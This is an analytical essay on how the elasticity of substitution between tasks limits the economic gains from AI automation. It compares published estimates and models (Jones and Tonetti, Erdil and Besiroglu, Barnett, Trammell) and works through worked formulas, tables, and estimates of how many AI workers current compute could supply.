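Until machines can do the lagging tasks, the gain from automating everything else depends more on σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, than on any other number. Nobody has measured σ directly for the tasks that AI may take over, so writers on both sides borrow estimates from elsewhere.

### The production function over tasks

A production function is a formula for the output that an economy gets from given amounts of its inputs. In the version that Jones and Tonetti use, the inputs are tasks. Without its term for general productivity, it reads:

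Y = (α₁Y₁^ρ + α₂Y₂^ρ + …)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Y is total output, Y₁ is how much of the first task the economy performs, and α₁ is that task's weight. The weights add up to 1.

The formula is simplest when σ is 0.5, because ρ is then −1, and raising a number to the power −1 means dividing 1 by it. Suppose there are two groups of tasks, cognitive and physical, with a weight of 0.5 each. Total output is 1 / (0.5/cognitive + 0.5/physical), so one unit of each gives an output of 1. If AI makes cognitive work unlimited, the first fraction shrinks to zero and output rises to 1/0.5, which is 2. Output can't rise further without more physical work. Any σ below 1 makes ρ negative, so the terms for unlimited tasks always shrink to zero and the remaining task limits output.

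When σ is 0, output equals the smaller of the two amounts. When σ is 1, the formula turns into a product, here the square root of cognitive work times the square root of physical work, and there is no ceiling. Economists call this the Cobb–Douglas function. The table starts with an output of 100, holds physical work fixed and increases cognitive work:

| σ | Twice as much cognitive work | Ten times as much | Unlimited |
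|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.3 | 125 | 134 | 135 |
| 0.5 | 133 | 182 | 200 |
| 1 | 141 | 316 | No limit |

If σ is 0.3, nearly all of the gain in output comes by the time AI has multiplied cognitive work by ten. If σ is 1, output triples again with every further tenfold increase in cognitive work. An error of 0.2 in σ therefore matters far more near the top of the range than near the bottom.

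Jones and Tonetti treat people and machines as perfect substitutes within a single task. If workers pick half of a harvest by hand and a combine gathers the rest, the two amounts add up to the full harvest. Shortages in their model arise only between tasks.

### Estimates from capital and labour

Statistical agencies record wages, the cost of capital such as machines and buildings, and how much labour and capital firms use, but none records the quantity and price of each task. Economists have therefore spent decades estimating σ between capital and labour from how much firms raise capital per worker when wages rise relative to the cost of capital. Since capital does some tasks and labour does the others, these estimates are a rough guide to substitution between tasks.

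*Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution* (Gechert, Havranek and colleagues, 2021) collected 3,186 of these estimates from 121 studies. The average was 0.9, close to the 1 that almost all central-bank models assume for convenience. But imprecise studies tended to report higher values, which is a sign of publication bias. Suppose the true value is 0.5 and a small sample can produce anything between 0 and 1. A researcher who gets 0.9 has a statistically significant result to publish, while one who gets 0.1 may try other methods until a larger number appears. Correcting for this bias lowered the average to 0.5.

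Gechert and colleagues then gave more weight to studies that compare industries instead of countries, and to those that use data on the cost of capital as well as wages. This lowered the figure to 0.3, with a 95 percent confidence interval that extends up to 0.6. They call 0.3 their best guess but acknowledge that other economists may prefer other methods.

Oberfield and Raval (2021), in *Micro Data and Macro Technology*, estimated σ for American manufacturing from data on individual factories. When wages rise, a factory can install more machines, and customers can switch to factories that already use more machines and can now undercut the rest. Both responses raise capital per worker in manufacturing as a whole. Counting both, Oberfield and Raval estimated a σ of 0.5 to 0.7, with a slight decline since the 1970s.

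Most other estimates are similar. Jones and Tonetti cite a value of 0.4 to 0.5 from Young's (2025) *Cointegrated Factor Augmenting Productivity Growth and Task Based Technical Change*. Knoblach and colleagues combined earlier American studies in *The Elasticity of Factor Substitution Between Capital and Labor* and found a range of 0.45 to 0.87. A few economists have higher estimates. *Micro Data and Macro Technology* lists one of 1.3 to 1.6 by Thomas Piketty.

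Jones and Tonetti treat all such figures as upper bounds on σ between tasks. Suppose wages rise by 10 percent relative to the cost of machines, and firms respond by using 5 percent more capital per worker. The measured elasticity is 0.5. But some of that response may come from firms giving machines tasks that people used to do, as when a supermarket installs self-service checkouts. If this accounts for 2 of the 5 points, only the other 3 reflect substitution between tasks, so σ is 0.3.

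This reasoning supports a value below 0.5, but not 0.3 in particular. If Gechert and colleagues are right that the capital–labour figure is itself 0.3, then σ between tasks is lower still and the ceiling is lower. If Oberfield and Raval are right, and new automation explains little of the response they measured, σ between tasks could be as high as 0.6. These estimates also average over every kind of task. Better route planning can save a parcel company a good deal of driving, but a surgeon still has to operate however well the operation is planned. The σ between cognitive work and the particular tasks that lag could therefore be well above or below the average.

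### The falling income share of computers

Jones and Tonetti's second piece of evidence is the income that owners earn from computers, as a share of American private business output. That share rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 percent in the late 1990s and has since fallen to about 3.0 percent, although a chip now holds 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. If σ were above 1, cheaper computing should have raised the share.

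The fall in computers' share from 4.3 to 3.0 percent fits a σ below 1, but its size doesn't fit a σ of 0.3 very well. If the price of computing has fallen tenfold relative to everything else since 2000, the share would have fallen to about 0.9 percent with a σ of 0.3. A fall to only 3.0 percent would require a σ of about 0.84. Jones and Tonetti's model can account for the difference, because computers were also taking over new tasks, and each one added its own cost share to theirs. The 3.0 percent is therefore the net result of two opposing forces, and we can't use it to distinguish a σ of 0.3 from one of 0.8 without also measuring how many tasks computers took over.

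For the same reason, the series is a poor guide to AI that replaces workers. When AI takes over bookkeeping, firms can spend on AI what they used to pay bookkeepers. The share of income going to computers could rise for years as AI moved into one occupation after another, and would fall only once the effect of lower prices outweighed the effect of AI taking on new tasks. Because the series covers information-processing equipment, it may also miss income that has moved from hardware to software.

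European data suggest easier substitution. Jerbashian (2026), in *On the elasticity of substitution between labor and ICT and IP capital*, separates information and communication technology (ICT) and intellectual property (IP) from traditional capital. The data cover nine European countries from 1996 to 2020, according to an earlier version (Jerbashian, 2024). Together, ICT and IP capital substitute for labour with a σ above 1, while traditional capital complements it. Jerbashian attributes most of the decline in labour's share of income to ICT and IP capital. For all capital combined, σ is below 1 but rising.

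AI is much more like the newer capital than like a lathe or a warehouse, so this evidence seriously challenges the use of 0.3. But a σ above 1 between computers and labour in general could mean only that computers do clerical work well, which would make clerks easy to replace. Electricians and nurses could still be as hard to do without as Jones and Tonetti assume.

### More time and better tools

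Substitution usually gets easier with time. If plumbers become very expensive, a hotel with a leak still has to pay one, but when it next renovates, it can reduce the hours of plumbing by putting bathrooms back to back or ordering them ready-made from a factory. If AI took over most cognitive work within five years, few buildings, roads or factories would come up for renewal in that time. σ could therefore be close to 0 during those years and considerably higher two decades later.

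Economists disagree about whether their estimates capture these slow adjustments. Studies that compare countries give higher values than studies that compare industries, and Gechert and colleagues' estimate of 0.3 is low partly because they discount the country studies. Countries differ in many ways that can distort the comparison. But some have had high wages for generations, long enough to redesign how they build and manufacture things, so the country studies may pick up substitution that the industry studies miss. If they do, 0.3 is too low for the long run.

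AI could also raise output by making people better at lagging tasks that it cannot do alone. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), a response to Jones and Tonetti, objects that their model excludes this, because in it either a person or a machine does each task. Suppose an electrician wears glasses that let an AI identify every cable behind the plaster, and finishes two houses in the time one used to take. This doubles the available amount of the lagging task, and therefore doubles the ceiling on output in the production function, whatever the value of σ.

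Jones and Tonetti doubt that people improve much at their own tasks. They think a graduate today would probably be only slightly better than one in 1950 at writing an essay or inverting a matrix without a computer. This comparison leaves out the help of a machine, which is what the objection is about. In their accounts, finding the cable would count as a separate subtask that AI had automated, leaving the electrician with only the connecting. Under either description, the electrician can wire a second house. But the model shows this only if it divides the work into such subtasks instead of using a broad label such as "wiring".

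### Barnett's remote-work model

Matthew Barnett argued for a far higher σ in *consequences of automating remote work*, published by Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress. He had OpenAI's GPT-4o classify the tasks in the US Labor Department's database of occupations, and it classed 34 percent of them as work that people can do entirely from home. His production function has the same form as Jones and Tonetti's but only two inputs, remote and non-remote workers. He tried σ values of 0.5 and 10, and considered 10 more likely. In his model, if AI multiplied the remote workforce by 100 to 1,000, the economy would double with a σ of 0.5 and grow more than tenfold with a σ of 10.

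The main evidence for a σ of 10 comes from the Covid-19 pandemic. About a third of American workers switched to working from home in 2020, yet GDP fell by only about 9 percent between the last quarter of 2019 and the second quarter of 2020. Much of that fall may have happened because millions of people stopped working altogether. Barnett infers that remote work can readily replace work done in person. Fitting the production function to these data gave a σ of 12.9, which he advises readers not to treat as exact.

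The pandemic is weak evidence about σ, because people who switched to working from home mostly did the same tasks as before, such as drafting contracts. The tasks that moved home were the easiest to move, while nurses, farm workers and warehouse staff carried on in person. Generous government spending also kept demand up. To estimate σ, an economist would need to see what happens when an economy does much more of the work that can be done remotely for each hour of nursing and farm work, and the pandemic did not produce that change.

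Barnett recognises another possible explanation, that people could already do many more tasks remotely than anyone had realised. He thinks this makes little difference, since AI could then replace more of the workforce, but it makes a large difference if σ is low. If remote tasks were half of the economy and σ were 0.3, unlimited remote work would raise output by 35 percent, as in the table above. If half of the displaced workers then moved to non-remote tasks, as Barnett assumes, output would about double, which is a large gain but far less than tenfold.

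For a second estimate, Barnett uses skilled and unskilled labour as stand-ins for remote and non-remote work. He cites a review of 682 estimates of the elasticity of substitution between them, most between 1 and 3, in which publication bias appeared to hide a true value closer to 4. Havranek, Irsova and colleagues (2021), in *Skilled and Unskilled Labor Are Less Substitutable than Commonly Thought*, reach the opposite conclusion, and also find higher values in studies that ignore that wages and the supply of skills may affect each other. In any case, skill is a loose stand-in for remote work, because some highly skilled workers, such as surgeons, have to work in person.

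Barnett's low value of 0.5 comes from studies of food and other goods, on the reasoning that few things are harder to replace than food. Those studies measure what shoppers buy and provide little evidence about production, where a missing electrician can hold up an entire building. The value of σ between remote and non-remote work could therefore be below 0.5.

The debate that followed in 2025 was largely about whether σ would stay the same as AI output expanded. Suppose a college can teach a course either online or in a workshop, and students like both equally. An online course takes nine hours of computer work and one hour of hands-on work, while a workshop takes one hour of computer work and nine of hands-on work. With 100 hours of each kind of work, the college can run ten online courses and ten workshops. As AI supplies more computer work, the college replaces workshops with online courses,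 and every ten extra hours allow one more course. Until the college has replaced every workshop, computer work is a perfect substitute for hands-on work.

When computer work reaches 900 hours, the college is running 100 online courses and no workshops. Another course would need another hour of hands-on work, and there is none left. So σ has dropped from infinity to zero. An economist who had measured σ earlier and assumed it would stay constant would predict 10,010 courses from 100,000 hours of computer work, but the college would still run only 100.

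Each way of teaching in this example uses fixed proportions of the two kinds of work, so all the flexibility comes from switching between ways of teaching. Hendrik Houthakker showed in 1955 that a whole economy can be flexible for the same reason. As *Micro Data and Macro Technology* explains, producers who each use fixed proportions can together behave as if σ were 1. An economy has far more than two methods to switch between, so σ would probably fall gradually as the easy switches ran out. The college also increased its courses fivefold before it reached the limit, so the objection is much stronger against a hundredfold rise in output than against a doubling.

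Jones and Tonetti's estimate of 0.3 for σ is open to the same criticism, since it comes from modest changes in wages and prices, and nobody has observed an economy with a thousand times as much cognitive work. In such an economy, σ might be lower if producers ran out of ways to substitute other work for the lagging task, or higher if the extra cognitive work went into inventing new production methods.

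### Measured growth when nothing lags

The economist Philip Trammell argues in *The ambiguous effect of full automation + new goods on GDP growth* (2025) that measured growth might not take off even if machines could do every task. His argument depends on how statisticians calculate real GDP growth. They average the growth in the quantity of each good, weighted by the good's share of spending. If a good takes 20 percent of spending and its quantity grows by 10 percent, it adds 2 percentage points to growth.

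Trammell's example begins with one good, such as food, and growth of 2 percent a year. A breakthrough then automates all production and makes a second good possible, such as virtual travel. People get less and less out of extra food, but they enjoy each extra trip as much as the last. For 14 years, productivity in both goods grows by 30 percent a year, and people put the whole gain into travel, until they consume 66 units of it for each unit of food. After that, productivity in food doubles every year, while productivity in travel stops improving. Food is only 1/67 of spending, so GDP grows by only 100/67, or about 1.5 percent. Without virtual travel, GDP would be growing by 100 percent a year, even though people would be worse off.

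Output still jumps in the example, growing about 67-fold over the 14 fast years. The example gives a reason to doubt that rapid growth would last, but Trammell does not consider it a very strong reason to expect slow growth after full automation.

Machines produce all of the slow good here, unlike the output of Baumol's slow sector. The physicist Jess Riedel replied to Trammell that this is still essentially the Baumol effect, because growth would have slowed once people had enough food even if both goods had been available from the start. Riedel concluded that past experience remains a reasonable guide, since nothing suggests that tastes will change abruptly just when AI arrives. Trammell accepted the comparison with Baumol but argued that the timing would not be a coincidence, because technology advanced enough to automate everything would also create products that people could not otherwise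 have made.

In the model in Trammell (2026), *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, the supply of every good eventually becomes infinite and the good becomes free, but GDP still grows at a constant rate. By then, people have moved their spending to newer goods. For example, anyone can open the *Canterbury Tales* in as many browser windows as they like, so nobody pays for more copies, and more copies would add nothing to GDP. Readers spend their money on new books, which are still scarce.

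Trammell also takes seriously the case for extremely fast growth, in which robots can make everything, including more robots, and output can grow as fast as they multiply. An octopus can produce 250,000 offspring in a year, which suggests that the physical limit on how fast complex machines can be copied is very high. But he sees about a one in three chance that something in fixed supply, such as natural beaches, historical artefacts or the human touch, will permanently keep GDP growth from exceeding ten times its present rate. When he adds the cases in which everything is automated and growth still stays low, he puts the odds that growth never passes that threshold at even. For the world economy, the threshold is about 30 percent a year, which is the usual definition of explosive growth.

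## Calculating the size of the jump

For any given σ, the gain in output depends on how much of the work lags and on what happens to the workers whose tasks AI takes over. In their simplest exercise, Jones and Tonetti assume that nothing else in the economy changes, so none of these workers move into the lagging tasks, while Erdil and Besiroglu assume that they all do. The two formulas are otherwise the same.

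### If nobody moves

Suppose an economy consists of 100 equally important tasks, and each gets one unit of input, such as an hour of work with the usual tools. Each task has a weight of 0.01 in the production function, so the hundred terms add up to 1 and total output is 1. AI then makes 90 of the tasks unlimited, and their terms shrink to zero because σ is below 1. The other ten add up to 0.1, which is f, the fraction of tasks that lag. Output is now:

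f^(1/ρ) = (1/f)^(σ/(1−σ))

The two sides are equal because 1/ρ is the same as −σ/(1−σ). If σ is 0.5, the exponent is 1 and output rises tenfold. If σ is 0.3, the exponent is 0.43 and output rises 2.7-fold. The ten lagging tasks get no more input than before, so the whole gain comes from substituting abundant work for some of the scarce work. If σ were 0, no substitution would be possible and output would not rise.

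### If everything moves

Erdil and Besiroglu start from a fixed stock of inputs that the economy can assign to any task. Once 90 tasks no longer need any of it, all 100 units go to the remaining ten, which get ten units each. In general, each lagging task gets 1/f units. Ten times as much of every task that still limits output means ten times as much output, so the earlier result has to be multiplied by 1/f:

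(1/f) × (1/f)^(σ/(1−σ)) = (1/f)^(1/(1−σ))

The table shows how many times larger output becomes:

| Tasks that lag | σ = 0.3, nobody moves | σ = 0.3, everything moves | σ = 0.5, nobody moves | σ = 0.5, everything moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.3 | 2.7 | 2 | 4 |
| 25% | 1.8 | 7.2 | 4 | 16 |
| 10% | 2.7 | 27 | 10 | 100 |
| 5% | 3.6 | 72 | 20 | 400 |

For any value of σ, the two results in a row differ by a factor of 1/f. When a tenth of tasks lag, for example, reallocation makes the result ten times larger. The house-building firm fits the same formulas with f = 0.6 and σ = 0, so its output rises by a factor of 1/0.6 if the office workers move and not at all if they don't.

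Jones and Tonetti's paper contains both exponents. Their accounting for American growth since 1950 includes the benefit of concentrating workers on fewer tasks, so it uses the exponent 1/(1−σ), as Erdil and Besiroglu's formula does. The smaller exponent, σ/(1−σ), appears in their thought experiments about infinite automation. In one, machines do 95 percent of tasks without limit and people do the last 5 percent forever. Jones and Tonetti put the gain at 20^(σ/(1−σ)), which is 3.6-fold when σ is 0.3.

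That seems too low for a long-run result, because workers would have decades to move. Jones and Tonetti estimate that people now do 19 percent of tasks. If all of them moved into the last 5 percent and were equally good at every task, output would rise by a factor of (19/5)^(1/0.7), or 6.7. Unlimited machine work on the other tasks would raise it another 26 percent, to about 8.5 times its starting level. The table's figure of 72 is much higher because it describes an economy that starts with its inputs spread evenly over every task, whereas American workers have already left four-fifths of the tasks on Jones and Tonetti's list.

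### The published cases

Nobody has a full list of an economy's tasks, so Jones and Tonetti replace the fraction of tasks with a cost share, which is easier to observe. If AI takes over work that makes up a share s of total cost, and nobody moves, output rises by a factor of (1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ)). Suppose σ is 0.5 and lagging tasks are only 10 percent of the list but make up 40 percent of costs. Output then rises 2.5-fold if nobody moves and about sixfold if everything moves. Using the fraction of tasks instead would give tenfold and a hundredfold.

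When the cost share s is small, the gain is roughly s × σ/(1−σ). With a σ of 0.5, the gain equals s, which is why Jones expects only a 2 percent gain from unlimited software. With the σ of 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti prefer, the gain from software is 0.9 percent, and with a σ of 0.75 it is 6 percent.

Their other case is cognitive work as a whole. Labour receives about two-thirds of American GDP, and they assume that cognitive work earns half of that, or a third of GDP. With a σ of 0.3, they calculate that unlimited cognitive work would raise output by 18 percent, or 19 percent without intermediate rounding. With a σ of 0.5, output would rise by 50 percent, and with 0.75 it would more than triple.

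Conversable Economist reports the same 19 percent gain from Jones's journal article, but the article uses different assumptions. In it, cognitive labour makes up half of all inputs, and with a σ of 0.3 the gain would be 35 percent. A gain of 19 percent fits a σ of 0.2, the value that Bayesian Investor attributes to the model. Jones appears to have raised the automated share and lowered σ, and the two changes cancel out.

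Erdil and Besiroglu's hundredfold gain comes from an f of 0.1 and a σ of 0.5. They chose σ from a range of 0.45 to 0.87 for capital and labour. The low end would give a 66-fold gain, and the high end would multiply output by 49 million. The second figure is absurd, and results from treating machine output as infinite. They conclude that a hundredfold gain would probably bring explosive growth unless the increase took much longer than a decade.

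They call this a "worst-case scenario" argument because it needs neither full automation nor faster technological progress. They consider it weaker than their other arguments for explosive growth, partly because nobody knows f. They see no obvious reason for f to be below 25 percent, and at 25 percent the hundredfold gain shrinks to 16-fold.

Erdil and Besiroglu also suggest that a σ below about a third would rule out massive gains. But by their own formula, output rises 32-fold with a σ of one-third and an f of 0.1. Even with a σ of 0, it rises tenfold, provided that everything can move.

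Three changes account for the gap between Jones and Tonetti's 1.19 and 100. Reducing the lagging share from two-thirds to a tenth raises the result from 1.19 to 2.7. Raising σ from 0.3 to 0.5 then brings it to 10, and full reallocation brings it to 100. Reallocation is the largest step only because so little work lags by that point. If two-thirds of the work lagged, reallocation would multiply the result by 1.5 rather than 10.

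### An example in which capital cannot move

The stock of inputs in Erdil and Besiroglu's formula includes buildings and machines as well as people, and these are much harder to move. An illustrative calculation, found in neither paper, shows how much this matters. Cognitive labour, physical labour and capital each account for a third of costs, σ is 0.3, and AI makes cognitive work unlimited. All three inputs start at 1:

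| What happens to the other inputs | Physical labour | Capital | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody moves | 1 | 1 | 1.19 |
| Displaced workers do physical work | 2 | 1 | 1.48 |
| All remaining inputs grow by half | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.78 |

In the first row, two terms of one-third each remain, and (2/3)^(−0.43) is 1.19. In the second row, doubling physical labour cuts its term to a fifth, so the terms add up to about 0.4, and 0.4^(−0.43) is 1.48. The third row is 1.5 times the first.

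The third row comes from Erdil and Besiroglu's formula and treats half of the displaced workers as if they had become lorries, cranes and warehouses. Former accountants could help to build cranes, but that takes time. Some inputs cannot grow at all. Conversable Economist points out that AI will not create more land or natural resources.

In the second row, twice as many people share the same vans and diggers. Capital is so scarce that even unlimited physical labour would raise output only to 1.60. If competition sets wages and the returns on capital, pay for physical work falls 63 percent below its level before AI, while the return on each machine rises to 3.7 times its earlier level. Investors would have a strong reason to build more equipment, so the third row becomes more realistic over time. If no displaced workers moved into physical work, physical workers' pay would instead rise by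 78 percent. The first to move would be paid well, but each further arrival would lower the pay of the rest.

Barnett's low estimate for Epoch AI, a doubling of output, ignores capital. The same formulas give a rough check. If remote work is 34 percent of the economy and σ is 0.5, unlimited remote work raises output 1.5-fold. If half of the displaced workers move to non-remote jobs, the non-remote workforce grows by 26 percent and the gain becomes 1.9-fold, close to Barnett's estimate. *Comment on Barnett (2025)* notes that he assumes remote tasks and automatable tasks largely overlap. If AI could do only half of the remote work, the gain would fall to about 1.3-fold.

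### Whether displaced workers can do lagging work

Full reallocation also assumes that a displaced bookkeeper wires a house as well as an electrician does. To relax this, let m be the fraction of displaced inputs that move, and q their productivity relative to the inputs already doing the lagging work. Output then rises by a factor of:

(1/f)^(σ/(1−σ)) × (1 + mq(1−f)/f)

The second bracket equals 1 if none of the displaced inputs move, and 1/f if they all move and are fully productive, as in Erdil and Besiroglu's case. Suppose a tenth of tasks lag, half of the displaced inputs move to them, and those inputs are half as productive as the ones already there. The bracket is then 3.25 instead of 10. Erdil and Besiroglu's hundredfold gain falls to 33-fold, and the 27-fold gain with a σ of 0.3 falls to about ninefold.

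Low skill reduces output less when equipment is scarce. In the example with fixed capital, output would rise to 1.39 instead of 1.48 if every displaced worker moved but did only half as much as an experienced one.

The value of q depends on which parts of a job AI takes over. *Beyond Job Displacement* (Autor and Thompson, 2026) distinguishes between automating an occupation's expert and inexpert tasks. If machines take the simple tasks, the remaining work demands more expertise, so fewer people can do it and its pay rises. Automating the most complex tasks lets more people qualify for the rest, which tends to lower pay.

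If AI could diagnose electrical faults and plan repairs, an electrician's remaining work would be mostly fitting and connecting, which a former bookkeeper might learn in months. If AI took over only the electrician's invoices, a newcomer would still need years of training. Workers would therefore move more easily into the lagging jobs that most limit output if AI simplified those jobs as well as replacing office work.

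Forethought's *The industrial explosion* predicts a similar effect on a large scale. In the first stage of the rapid industrial growth it describes, AI directs human labourers and raises their productivity at physical work, before robots replace them. A headset that told a novice which wire to connect could raise q considerably. It would help less with manual skill, and a licensing law could still bar the novice from doing the work.

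Even workers who could do the job have to find it first, as in the model of Korinek and colleagues. An unemployed person adds nothing to the lagging tasks, and neither does someone who retires early, so m starts near zero after a sudden wave of automation and rises as people find work.

### Finite machine output

Both formulas assume that AI does an unlimited amount of every automated task. Erdil and Besiroglu acknowledge that this assumption can overstate the gains. If AI could add only nine times the present input to each task, total input would rise tenfold and output would rise at most tenfold, even if every task were automated.

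The same limit matters when some tasks still lag. The next table assumes that a tenth of tasks lag and that all existing inputs have moved to them, leaving AI to do the rest:

| AI input to each automated task, relative to input today | Gain with σ = 0.3 | Gain with σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 times | 9.1 | 9.1 |
| 100 times | 26 | 53 |
| 1,000 times | 27 | 92 |
| Unlimited | 27 | 100 |

At nine times today's input, σ makes almost no difference, because automated tasks have nine units each and lagging tasks have ten, so neither is especially scarce. The two columns differ much only when AI supplies far more input. Reaching even half of Erdil and Besiroglu's hundredfold gain takes about 90 times today's input to each automated task.

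Jones and Tonetti's small gains require much less AI work, so a shortage of AI workers is a much less serious objection to them than to the hundredfold case. In the example with three inputs, doubling cognitive work while nobody moves raises output by 14 percent, which is most of the 19 percent that an unlimited amount would add.

*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* suggests adding digital workers to Jones and Tonetti's model as a separate kind of labour that grows with investment in AI. This could relieve the shortage caused by slow growth in human labour. But digital workers who cannot lay bricks help with bricklaying only by freeing people to do it. Adding more digital workers would move an economy down the table but would not remove the limit in the last row.

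### How many AI workers existing chips could run

In 2023 Erdil and Besiroglu estimated that all the world's computing hardware could run at most 100 million simulated workers, assuming a human brain's computing power is 10^15 operations a second. They pointed out that even AI software as good as a person could not have multiplied the world's labour at the time, because there were too few machines to run it on.

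AI chips alone now provide computing power on a similar scale. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reports a January 2026 estimate, based on chip sales, that the world's AI chips match 15 million of Nvidia's widely used H100 chips. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, one H100 can in principle perform 1,979 trillion operations a second at 8-bit precision, which is about two brains by Erdil and Besiroglu's measure. Fifteen million could therefore perform about 3 × 10^22 operations a second, equal to 30 million brains. That is 30 times the computing power that Restrepo quoted for all the world's computers combined.

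Chips rarely reach their rated speed. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* assumes that they achieve 5 to 30 percent of it when running models, which would reduce 30 million brains to between 1.5 and 9 million. But software can run all 168 hours of the week, while a full-time employee works about 40. With both adjustments, the chips could replace about 6 to 37 million full-time workers. If a brain needs 10^16 operations a second, a higher estimate that Erdil and Besiroglu also mention, the figures are ten times smaller.

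Epoch AI prefers to count tokens, the chunks of text that a language model reads and writes. It estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5 produced about 19 trillion tokens a day in 2025. A person thinking at 380 words a minute for eight hours gets through the equivalent of 240,000 tokens, which would make GPT-5 equal to 80 million workers. But GPT-5 used between 100,000 and a million tokens on software tasks that take a skilled person an hour. At that rate, a full day's work takes 0.8 to 8 million tokens, and GPT-5 would be equal to 2.4 to 24 million workers.

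Combining the two methods gave a central estimate of 7 million, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. Dividing OpenAI's computing power by that of a brain gave only about 100,000, but this depends on a guess about the brain's computing power. The token count depends on how efficiently a particular model works. It seems the better guide to current AI, but only for tasks the model can already do.

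OpenAI was using about 480,000 H100 equivalents to run its models at the time. If all 15 million H100 equivalents in the world ran models as efficiently, they could do the work of roughly 220 million people. That figure is generous because AI companies also need chips for training and experiments. 01.me's *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026), a blogger's analysis, estimates that there were only 6.8 million AI workers worldwide in early 2026. One of its three methods divides the AI industry's annual revenue of about $90 billion by the cost of an AI worker, so it measures what customers pay for and may miss unused capacity.

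The world has about 3.5 billion human workers, so even 220 million AI workers would add only 6 percent to the workforce. If each did as much as an average person, output could rise by at most about 6 percent, however well people moved between tasks. Epoch AI likewise concludes that 7 million digital workers would be too few to drive explosive growth, even if AI could do every human job. Supplying nine times the present labour on nine-tenths of tasks would take about 28 billion AI workers, roughly 130 times the generous figure of 220 million.

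But the supply of chips is growing much faster than any human workforce could. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew from 103,000 H100 equivalents in 2023 to 1.7 million in 2025. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Broadcom's shipments of TPUs, the AI chips designed by Google, at 2 million H100 equivalents in the third quarter of 2026, double the previous quarter's total. Those shipments alone equal more than an eighth of the world's January stock, so the January figure is well out of date. Better software could also get more work out of each chip.

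While chips remain scarce, their price determines which tasks AI takes over. Epoch AI estimated that an hour-long debugging task cost $1 to $10 with GPT-5, compared with $50 to $100 for a software engineer. This gap would narrow if AI could do the engineer's whole job. If one chip could replace an engineer paid $200,000 a year, companies would bid up its rent towards that sum, and an office clerk paid $40,000 would cost less than the chip.

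Erdil and Besiroglu allow for this by counting a task as lagging if a capable AI would cost at least as much as a person. The clerk's work would then belong to f even though AI could do it. It would stop lagging once enough new chips had brought the rent down.

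## Spreading the gain over time

Spread over different numbers of years, four of the gains calculated earlier imply these average yearly growth rates, not counting the growth that would have happened without AI:

| Total gain | In 1 year | Over 5 years | Over 10 years | Over 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.19-fold (unlimited cognitive work, nobody moves) | 19% | 3.5% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| 1.48-fold (the same, but displaced workers do physical work) | 48% | 8.2% | 4.0% | 1.3% |
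| 27-fold (a tenth of tasks lag, σ = 0.3, everything moves) | 2,600% | 93% | 39% | 12% |
| 100-fold (a tenth of tasks lag, σ = 0.5, everything moves) | 9,900% | 151% | 58% | 17% |

The hundredfold gain averages at least 30 percent a year only if it arrives within about 17 and a half years. The 27-fold gain would have to arrive within 12 and a half years, and the 1.48-fold gain within 18 months.

The size of the gain depends on σ, on how much work lags and on how many workers and machines move, not on whether tasks are automated at nearly the same time. An economy that automated one task at a time for a century could end up at the same level of output, though near-simultaneous automation gets it there sooner. But the larger gains also need things that take time. Spreading the hundredfold gain over five years assumes that nearly all workers and equipment can move to the last tenth of tasks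 in that time, and that chip makers can supply hundreds of billions of AI workers.

### Growth near the end of automation

The gain is unlikely to arrive in equal yearly portions. Erdil and Besiroglu consider machines that take over 1 percent of today's tasks every year. Because tasks are complements, output grows slowly at first and extremely fast towards the end, when machines remove the last bottlenecks. The formula behind their hundredfold gain gives these rates when σ is 0.5:

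| Share of tasks that people do, from the start to the end of the year | Growth in that year |
|---|---|
| 100% to 99% | 2% |
| 50% to 49% | 4% |
| 20% to 19% | 11% |
| 10% to 9% | 23% |
| 5% to 4% | 56% |

Growth passes 30 percent in the year when the share falls from 8 to 7 percent. This is part of their answer to the objection that automation will be too slow for explosive growth. They accept that a long enough delay would prevent such growth. If output rose 10,000-fold at an even pace over 80 years, it would grow by only 12 percent a year. But they think the transition could take 30 to 40 years at the slowest, and the same rise spread evenly over 35 years would mean growth of 30 percent a year.

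The surge at the end happens only if machines take over the same number of tasks each year, however hard the remaining ones are. If they instead take over a fixed fraction of the remaining tasks, such as 1.7 percent a year, the same formula gives steady growth of 3.5 percent a year and no surge. The record since 1950 looks more like the second pattern. By Jones and Tonetti's estimates, machines took over about 0.9 percent of the listed tasks per year between 1950 and 1975, 0.7 percent between 1975 and 2000, and 0.4 percent between 2000 and 2023. AI would have to reverse that slowdown for the last tasks to be automated as quickly as the early ones.

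### Why gradual automation produces no jump

These formulas assume that a task gets unlimited machine work as soon as people stop doing it. Jones and Tonetti show that when machines improve gradually, the switch from people to machines itself adds nothing to productivity.

Suppose an insurer pays clerks $30 for each claim they process. A machine could process a claim for $60, and its cost falls a little every month. The insurer keeps the clerks until the machine's cost reaches $30, and then it switches. It saves nothing at first, because the machine and the clerk cost the same. If clerks would still have cost $30, the insurer saves $5 per claim when the machine's cost falls to $25, and $10 when it falls to $20.

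In Jones and Tonetti's accounts, the immediate contribution of automation is proportional to the difference between what the newly automated task costs with labour and what it costs with capital. If machines, workers' skills, wages and the price of capital all change smoothly, every task is automated when the two costs are equal, so the immediate contribution is zero. The gain from concentrating workers on fewer tasks is offset by the loss from spreading the existing stock of machines over more tasks. This spreading of capital helps to explain why the measured productivity of capital as a whole in American private business has fallen by 1 percent a year since 1950, even though individual machines kept improving.

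Now suppose no machine can process a claim at any price until a new AI model does it for $3. The cost of automation never passes through $30, so the insurer saves $27 on the first claim. If this happens in the same year to tasks that make up 20 percent of all costs, the economy can produce its old output at 82 percent of the old cost, even if firms use no more of those tasks than before. If the workers and equipment this frees are just as productive elsewhere, output rises by 22 percent.

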